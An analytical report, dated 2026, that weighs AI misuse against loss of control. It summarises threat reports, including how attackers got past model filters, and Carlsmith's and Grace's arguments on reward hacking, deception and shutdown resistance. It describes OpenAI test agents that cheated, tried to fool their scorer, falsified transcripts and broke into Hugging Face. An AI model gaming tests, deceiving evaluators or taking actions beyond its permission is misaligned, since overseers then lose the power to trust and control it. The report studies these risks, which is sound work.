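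It is hard to tell whether self-interest leads AI companies to understate or overstate the danger. A company selling a model has a reason to rate it as safe, but one offering shares to the public has a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Anthropic told investors in October that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons. This disclosure adds little to the system cards, because it comes from the same company and presumably rests on the same tests.

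CB-1 doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, which measured what novices did with models from 2025. Anthropic is judging what a much stronger model might let somebody do, and erring on the side of caution. Together, the evidence suggests that AI gave novices modest help in 2025 and probably gives them more now, though nobody has measured how much more.

### Scientists using Claude for risky biology

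Anthropic has also looked for dangerous biology among its users. Its threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases, all involving working scientists rather than novices. In one, a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. One user wanted help with a grant application for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the request, and the platform's developers later routed such requests to more permissive models from other companies.

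In another case, a researcher used thousands of messages to plan experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The filters kept this work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. A third user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on how poxviruses (the family that includes smallpox) evade the immune system, and the filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

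These cases show that some of the people most able to make a dangerous pathogen already want AI's help and will go to some trouble to get it. Even a small relative uplift for them could matter more than a large one for a novice, whose chance of success starts close to zero. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines. It also doesn't think the cases show that an attack is imminent.

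### Who has used AI in cyberattacks?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate.

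Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In a typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an exploit, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. People also chose the targets and decided what data to take. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check them. The harm was espionage, which can be serious for the victims but is far less severe than mass death.

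The share of work done by AI isn't the same as uplift. The well-funded state group could have broken into some of these systems with its own staff, and it relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. AI saved it labour, but we don't know how many of the break-ins depended on AI.

The breach of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 exposed far more people. An unknown person told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks and write programs to exploit them, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in 'a significant evolution in offensive capability'* also attributes the attack to one person, who used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attacker combined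 manual techniques with automation and took about 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million records. The number of records exceeds Mexico's population, probably because the taxpayer files cover organisations as well as individuals, as Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* notes.

All these accounts rely on one Israeli security start-up, Gambit Security, and some details changed over time. In March, Paganini (2026) reported in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* that the victims were ten agencies and a financial institution, and that the attacker had sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts. By April, the reported number of victims was at least nine public bodies. The attacker used at least 20 security flaws, so the attack probably succeeded in good part because defences were poor.

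Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. These are five of its cyber cases:

| Attackers | What people did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably a known state group | Chose targets and refined automated workflows | More than 20 organisations targeted; hundreds of gigabytes stolen |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | More than a terabyte taken from one victim, including millions of payment card records |
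| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Built the tools, reviewed results and joined in some break-ins | About 50 organisations targeted; records of students and citizens stolen |
| One French-speaking political activist | Directed a team of AI agents | At least 14 of 42 targets breached; private data on political opponents published |
| A Russian-speaking criminal actor | Kept a list of targets and launched agents against them | 26 gigabytes taken from one victim; about 30 AI companies attacked in four days |

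In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic describes, AI carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. More autonomy did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic concludes that AI makes attacks cheaper and faster but leaves what attackers can gain largely unchanged. If this is right, AI should greatly increase the number of attacks but have less effect on how bad the worst ones are.

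That conclusion may not last, because the attackers weren't using the best models. Apart from one case of copying a model's outputs, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, the most capable it had released. The gap in ability could be large. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known security flaws in an Anthropic test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2, the publicly available version, blocks requests to write exploits, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos.

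Tests by others also measure what models could do, not what attackers have done. Two models stalled partway through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, but stronger closed models have come out since, so that result doesn't show the current limit. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its "Critical" cyber rating in September 2026, but this is another developer's judgement of its own model and isn't based on real attacks.

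### Newcomers or established groups?

If only skilled groups benefit from AI, limiting broad access would do little to stop attacks. The documented cases are mixed. The Chinese and Russian state groups and some of the extortionists already had money, staff and experience. For them, AI replaced labour they might otherwise have hired.

The French-speaking activist is better evidence for the danger of broad access. Anthropic thinks a campaign of this size would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Claude helped the activist develop a new way to take over WordPress websites, and the activist also built a search engine for exposing political opponents. But the activist wrote a custom scanner and planted hidden backdoors, so they may have been quite skilled already. The amateur who breached 14 companies with two commercial coding agents is a clearer example of a newcomer. Anthropic's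 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes another, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

Nearly all of the cyber attackers, skilled or not, depended on widely available models. The Chinese state group used the same coding product as ordinary programmers. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid AI service. Some ShinyHunters affiliates switched their attacks to a victim's AI account as soon as they had its keys, which gave them free computing and made the activity look like the victim's own. Vetting new customers wouldn't have stopped the attackers who used stolen keys, but limiting what the model does for ordinary accounts might have. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time.

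These reports show that novices sometimes succeed, but are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens or what proportion of attackers are novices. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which probably favours ambitious attackers over ordinary ones. It also sees only the use of Claude, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately may be invisible to every developer.

### Frequent misuse, but no catastrophe

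Criminals, spies and activists now use AI regularly, and some have harmed very large numbers of people by stealing their data. None of the attacks described here is known to have killed anyone. In the cyber case that came closest to physical harm, extortionists targeting an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

Weapons programmes came closer to lethal use. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had a working weapon. A weapon of this kind could kill many people, but killing a million would require a far more destructive one.

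The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk had been 10%, the chance of getting through the past three years without a catastrophe would have been 73%, compared with 97% if the yearly risk had been 1%. Three safe years therefore favour the lower figure by only about 4 to 3. They are even weaker evidence about the coming years, when attackers will have better models.

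A laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than a longer list of data thefts, especially if the trial were large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success. It would also be more informative to learn that AI had helped a group already trying to make a biological weapon overcome a particular obstacle.

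## How could people lose control of AI systems?

Loss of control, unlike misuse, could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. Ordinary faults in a complicated system could combine into a disaster before anyone understands them. Developers could train an AI that pursues a goal nobody chose and resists correction. Or institutions could gradually hand decisions to AI until people have hardly any influence over the results.

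### Accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however careful the staff are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in.

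Perrow's best-known example is the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. In 1979 a valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Readings from other instruments seemed to show too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted. Nobody intended this, and the stuck valve alone would have been easy to deal with.

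Perrow's critics point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have very good safety records. His claim that accidents are inevitable in such systems therefore seems too strong. But networks of AI agents are also complex and tightly coupled. Their developers can't predict from the code how an agent will react to an unusual input, and agents can act much faster than people can check their actions.

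*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses an established engineering method to look for ways people could lose control of AI systems. STAMP, a model of accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe as long as it stays within certain limits, and an accident happens when its controller fails to keep it there. The controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, chooses actions based on its picture of the process it controls and gets feedback through sensors or reports.

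STPA is the method of analysis that goes with this model. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, i.e. who or what controls what, and with what feedback.
3. Find the control actions that would be unsafe, including actions that come too late or not at all.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

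Barrett and colleagues illustrate their version with an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Suppose the agents flag threatening messages for human analysts. The people being watched start using new slang that the agents don't recognise, so the number of alarms falls. The managers conclude that the threat has fallen too and move half the analysts to other work. When an alarm finally comes, nobody reads it in time. Every agent does what its developers trained it to do. The managers lose control because they are wrong about the threat and the feedback they get can't correct them.

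STPA can find this failure, which a search for faulty parts would probably miss. But the analysis covers only a simple arrangement. Barrett and colleagues say they haven't yet fully addressed systems with many agents, AI that modifies itself, or systems that no single controller runs. They also leave out alignment and consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than today's. STPA can help an operator find weak points, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

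### Degrees of loss of control

In the STAMP sense, people lose control whenever a system leaves its safe limits, which must happen somewhere every day. Most of these failures have no place in a comparison with attacks that could kill a million people. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a way to separate them. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed them by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three degrees:

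- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but too little to reach the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can contain it, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as when humanity becomes extinct.

An agent that wipes a company's customer records is a deviation. A weeks-long blackout caused by AI systems running a power grid would be bounded loss of control. The boundaries between these categories are rough, partly because Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. A market crash can be very expensive and over within a day, while a program that copies itself around the internet may do little damage and be almost impossible to remove.

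Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which covers strict loss of control and the worst bounded cases. An accident that killed a million people would normally be bounded, since the survivors could eventually stop it. Anyone who counts a million deaths as a misuse catastrophe, but counts only extinction as loss of control, is therefore setting a much higher bar for loss of control than for misuse.

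Stix and colleagues argue that solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause loss of control. From then on, either misalignment or a "pure malfunction" could trigger that loss. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, because nobody can guarantee that malfunctions will never happen.

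This conclusion depends on how fast the danger falls. If the yearly chance of a disastrous malfunction stayed at 0.5%, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 39%. If it started at 0.5% and halved every ten years, the total chance would never exceed about 10%, however long the period. Aviation became much safer as engineers learned from crashes, and AI could do the same if early accidents are small enough to learn from.

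### How training can produce unintended goals

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) explains why a misaligned AI could be worse than an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI whose goal conflicts with ours might work against the people trying to stop it.

Developers mostly train an AI by adjusting it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on some measure, rather than by writing its goals directly. The measure may not match what they want. One team rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another team used human ratings to train a robot hand to grasp an object, and the AI learned to move the hand so that it only looked to the raters as if it was grasping. These mistakes were easy to spot, but Carlsmith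 worries that people will find it harder to judge the behaviour of systems whose actions they can't follow.

Even a perfect measure may not be enough, because training selects for good behaviour rather than for a particular motive. Suppose developers train an AI to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI could learn to look for green arrows rather than the exit, and it would score perfectly until somebody moved the arrow. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want things like sex and status, and many use birth control.

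Carlsmith gives several reasons why this might be common. A substitute goal can be simpler to learn than the intended one, or give quicker feedback. More worryingly, an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training because good behaviour leads to deployment, where it would have more influence. Only a few possible goals involve caring about good behaviour for its own sake. But an AI that really cares about the intended goal might perform best, and developers can search for situations that expose bad goals. Carlsmith treats how common the problem is as an open empirical question.

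Teaching an AI what people want doesn't solve this. If developers rewarded a very capable AI with bananas for doing as they asked, it could come to understand their wishes perfectly and still care only about bananas.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, gives a more down-to-earth explanation of why OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. It says the agents had cheated in training without anyone noticing, and that the resulting rewards taught them to cheat and to hide it. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They may be right, but their explanation is very close to Carlsmith's. The developers rewarded apparent success, and the agents learned tactics that the developers didn't want. Whether an AI has a will of its own matters less than whether it keeps using such tactics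 when the stakes are higher.

The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent concept, because people use the word both when a model obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys by hacking a website. This is a fair criticism of loose usage, but it doesn't apply to the narrower definition of misalignment as having unintended goals, under which the bioweapon case is only misuse.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small errors in an AI's goals would be disastrous. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. An AI whose values fell within the normal human range might be no worse. Grace compares learning values to learning to generate pictures of faces. A system trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a person drawing from memory might.

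The comparison is reassuring about AI that learns values imperfectly, but not about AI that only pretends to have learned them, because such an AI could have almost any goal. Grace accepts this exception. Much therefore depends on whether training produces AI that pretends. Good scores can't rule this out, because an AI that was pretending would score well too.

### Why many goals give a reason to seek power

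An AI that plans ahead and understands its situation could seek power even if its unintended goal has nothing to do with power, because power helps with most goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

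OpenAI saw a simple version of this when it trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders got rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the room. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could have used them to climb in. Carlsmith cautions that the simulated world was very simple, that it isn't clear the AIs were planning, and that the experimenters weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

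A simple example shows when an AI would have a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose an AI's only goal is to finish a task, and it is sure to succeed if it keeps running. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first, so it has an 80% chance of success if it leaves the switch alone. If it tries to disable the switch, the operators might notice and switch it off immediately. If there is a 50% chance that they notice, resisting lowers the AI's chance of success to 50%. If there is only a 5% chance, resisting raises it to 95%. In this example, the AI has a reason to resist whenever the operators are less likely to catch it than they would have been to switch it off anyway.

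The example also shows why good behaviour in a weak AI tells us little about a strong one with the same goal. The weak AI behaves because it would probably fail. (An AI that also cared about obeying its operators would have a reason to leave the switch alone even if it was sure to succeed.)

Grace's main objection here is that a takeover is rarely worth the effort. Taking over the universe would help her find romance, she says, but it is so expensive and difficult that trying would be absurd. The same is true of nearly every human goal, so why should an AI be different? Carlsmith answers that people seek power when it is easy to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This doesn't really contradict Grace, who agrees that a takeover would be easier for AI than for her and asks how much easier,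 so their disagreement is about capability. If a takeover remained difficult even for very capable systems, most of them would have better ways to pursue their goals.

An AI would also need long-term goals to have a reason to take over. An AI that cares only about winning its current chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources. Grace doubts that companies will have much use for AI with goals a century away, since people rarely plan that far ahead. But a takeover might take less time than that, and businesses do want AI to run factories and manage research programmes. Carlsmith thinks that training on long sequences of steps would tend to produce longer-term goals by default.

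Developers could also train AI not to consider grabbing power at all. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, because training would presumably select strongly against any power-seeking that people can observe. But the AI would have to understand how power works, pursue a goal that power would serve, and consistently overlook the connection, which he calls "a delicate dance". Most people similarly never consider murder as a way to get what they want, but Carlsmith notes that murder rarely serves their goals anyway.

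### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turns these ideas into an argument with six premises and gives each a rough probability. The argument is about systems that plan, understand how gaining power would affect the world, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true by 2070.

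| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
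| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises.

Much of the argument depends on premises 3 and 5. For premise 3, Carlsmith expects developers to find many problems in testing and to avoid releasing systems they distrust. But an AI might hide its goals, and competition might lead companies to release it despite their doubts. For premise 5, he stresses that $1 trillion of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) is far from the end of human power. Governments would probably respond to such an event with recalls, new laws or even bans. These might still fail if the underlying technical problem remained unsolved and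 careful developers kept falling behind reckless ones. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a single AI takes over or that AI improves overnight, though faster improvement would leave less time to respond.

Some of these numbers now look out of date. Companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and attackers use them, so the incentives in premise 2 are much less speculative than they were in 2021. Treating premises 1 and 2 as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives a risk of about 10%. Grace suggested in August 2022 that demand might be mostly for systems like GPT, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring about anything in the world. The demand for agents counts heavily against that suggestion, but less against her related point that a system can plan and act like somebody running a shop without trying to control everything that might affect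 the shop.

### The chain of assumptions

A common objection to this scenario is that it needs too many things to go wrong. Ten independent premises that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true, and few premises about AI in 2070 deserve a probability as high as 90%. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt. The whole picture seems to him like one very specific way things could go, and he thinks such visions of the future are generally wrong.

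But multiplying premises can also make a risk look too small. When people estimate the probability of one premise, they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. For example, if misaligned AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, a lot must have gone wrong with both the technology and the institutions meant to supervise it, so the chance of even worse damage should be much higher than it looks today. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the result. Carlsmith tried to check for this by using only three premises, and still got about 5%. He doesn't think this removes the possible bias, because he was already used to his original six.

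Because the estimate multiplies several probabilities, small errors in each can change it a lot. Raising each of premises 2 to 5 by ten percentage points doubles the result to about 10%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to about 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%. The estimate is therefore much more useful for finding where two people disagree than for comparing with an estimate of the risk from misuse.

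The other reply is that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system might seek power without having all the abilities in Carlsmith's definition. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. His estimate also excludes every catastrophe that doesn't involve power-seeking.

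Suppose power-seeking has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic loss of control and, using invented numbers for the other routes, accidents have a 2% chance and a gradual handover of decisions has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is then between 5%, if the routes overlap as much as possible, and 12%, if no two can happen together. The actual figure is probably in between, because all three depend on people giving capable AI a lot of responsibility. The long chain of steps is therefore a good objection to confidence in one detailed story, but a weak reason to dismiss loss of control altogether. It would be just as unfair to dismiss misuse because one particular attack needs many steps.

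### Would more intelligent systems win?

Premise 5 requires AI systems to defeat people who are trying to stop them. Grace thinks many arguments for this overrate intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from accumulated and shared knowledge, and from institutions that help people cooperate. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, and an AI slightly cleverer than him wouldn't have reduced the work to an afternoon.

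The cleverest people do not run the world. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and people could deny AI all of these. People will also have their own AI tools, which should narrow the gap between them and any AI that acts against them.

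These points are convincing for a single system slightly more capable than a person, but less so for many copies that work together and have read most of what people have written. Grace herself expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and says the outcome depends on how much AI labour there is and how much of it serves the AI's own goals. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned AI could pay, persuade or threaten people, so it could get human help without legal rights. It might also behave well for years after its release, until resisting was worth the risk.

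Grace's most interesting objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that don't match humanity's, seek power, and can do things no individual can. By similar reasoning they should have destroyed us, but they cause problems that we can mostly manage. She considers several replies, such as that corporations aren't coherent or clever enough, or that they consist of people, who can rein them in.

 

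The last of these replies seems the most important. A company that wants to do something terrible needs employees to carry it out, and they can refuse, leak documents or resign. A company that runs on AI would have far fewer people who could do any of this.

### Gradual loss of influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. This could happen without any AI seeking power or deceiving anyone.

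People could lose control of AI systems through a series of steps that each seem sensible to whoever takes them. For example, a bank might use an AI to recommend which loans to approve. At first, staff check every recommendation. They rarely find a mistake, so the bank starts checking only one in ten, and later only those that draw complaints. Rival banks have to do the same or charge more. The regulator can't keep up with the number of decisions, so it buys an AI to supervise the banks. Twenty years later, few people know how to assess a loan, and a politician who dislikes the results would have to rebuild a whole profession to change them.

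People can delegate work to AI systems without losing control of them. Shareholders, for example, let managers run a company but keep control as long as they can tell when the managers are doing badly and replace them. People lose control when they can no longer recognise a bad result, have no workable alternative, or can't overcome the competitive pressure to carry on delegating.

The strongest reason to doubt that AI would end up with the power is that people would own the AI systems. Grace points out that AI systems probably won't receive wages, so the money they earn will go to their human owners. If the owners keep real authority, the result is power concentration rather than loss of control, though that may still be bad for everyone else. But the owners might have only formal authority if they can't judge their AI's advice and would go bankrupt if they ignored it.

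Distrust should also slow the handover. As Grace notes, people who can't verify what an AI will do have a reason to prefer human workers with simpler tools. This protection is likely to weaken as AI builds up a good record, even though a good record in ordinary times is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a crisis.

The evidence for this route is thinner than for the others. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it is so uncertain, and Barrett and colleagues don't yet fully cover systems with no single controller. This route also fits badly into a ranking by deaths, because people could permanently lose their influence over the future without anyone dying. A threshold of a million deaths would exclude that outcome.

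## What do tests and incidents show about loss of control?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person asking them to. Two long reports on the attack came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents sent each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the behaviour of AI systems.

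### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. Each agent received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, the flag. The instructions warned that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

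Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July one of them found it could leave messages for the others in a shared software store, and within hours more than 50 agents were using it as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

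The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting their flags. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool or tamper with the scorer they expected. One agent with a very large budget coordinated others by sending out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn from them.

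The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day the agents found a way into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join. About 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They found little that would have helped them fool the scorer.

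### What the agents were after

The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
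|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records from private datasets | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and the first two motives are hard to separate, since an agent could want old records in order to study the scorer. A model's written reasoning may also not show everything that drives its behaviour. The difference between the reports still matters, because agents that study how to deceive their evaluator, rather than just stealing the answer to one test, are developing skills that could also help them evade human supervision.

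The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. When an agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for data, a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of an outsider, and the first obeyed. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits this restraint. But a more typical agent reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, so it should carry on. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

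Some agents also falsified their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer and reasoned very little about fooling people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts Wijk and colleagues received from OpenAI, unless the company means a different set of logs.

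### How people found and stopped it

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself. It reported the break-in to the police and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI linked it to the breach the next day.

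OpenAI had missed earlier chances. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test, saying there was no need. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company took the store offline, replaced it and fixed the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

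The attack on Hugging Face ended partly through luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think, but aren't sure, that an unexpected outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents noticed their login details no longer worked, and either waited or reported it on the message board.

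OpenAI took longer to clear its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

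### Missing safeguards and bad lessons

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that customers' agents receive and without the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its product setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure, and that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

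A hundredfold reduction would be very valuable if it held up, but it may not be enough when companies run huge numbers of agents. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board like this one. The chance that at least one starts a board is about 86%. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold lowers this to 2%, but with two million agents it is back to 86%. One agent can be enough, because others copy it. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined.

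About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cyber classifiers off. The research model's training had unintentionally rewarded misbehaviour, which is the process Carlsmith warned about. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating, and probing of off-limits systems, became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model.

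OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. That seems too reassuring, because agents started message boards in May, in June and twice on 8 July, so the behaviour did not depend on one unlikely discovery. OpenAI's better explanation is that some of the agents had learned the behaviour in training, which would make it easier to prevent. But impossible tasks are also common outside tests. Customers ask for files that no longer exist or set deadlines that nobody could meet, and an agent that never gives up could respond to these as badly as it did to ExploitGym.

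The outside investigation was limited. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators took no payment and believe nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They spent six days on the work and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, so they could not rule out that it misled them.

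### Other breaches and the UK tests

Anthropic disclosed in late July that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, had hacked into three organisations during tests. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a model got around another company's security. Google has also disclosed a breach.

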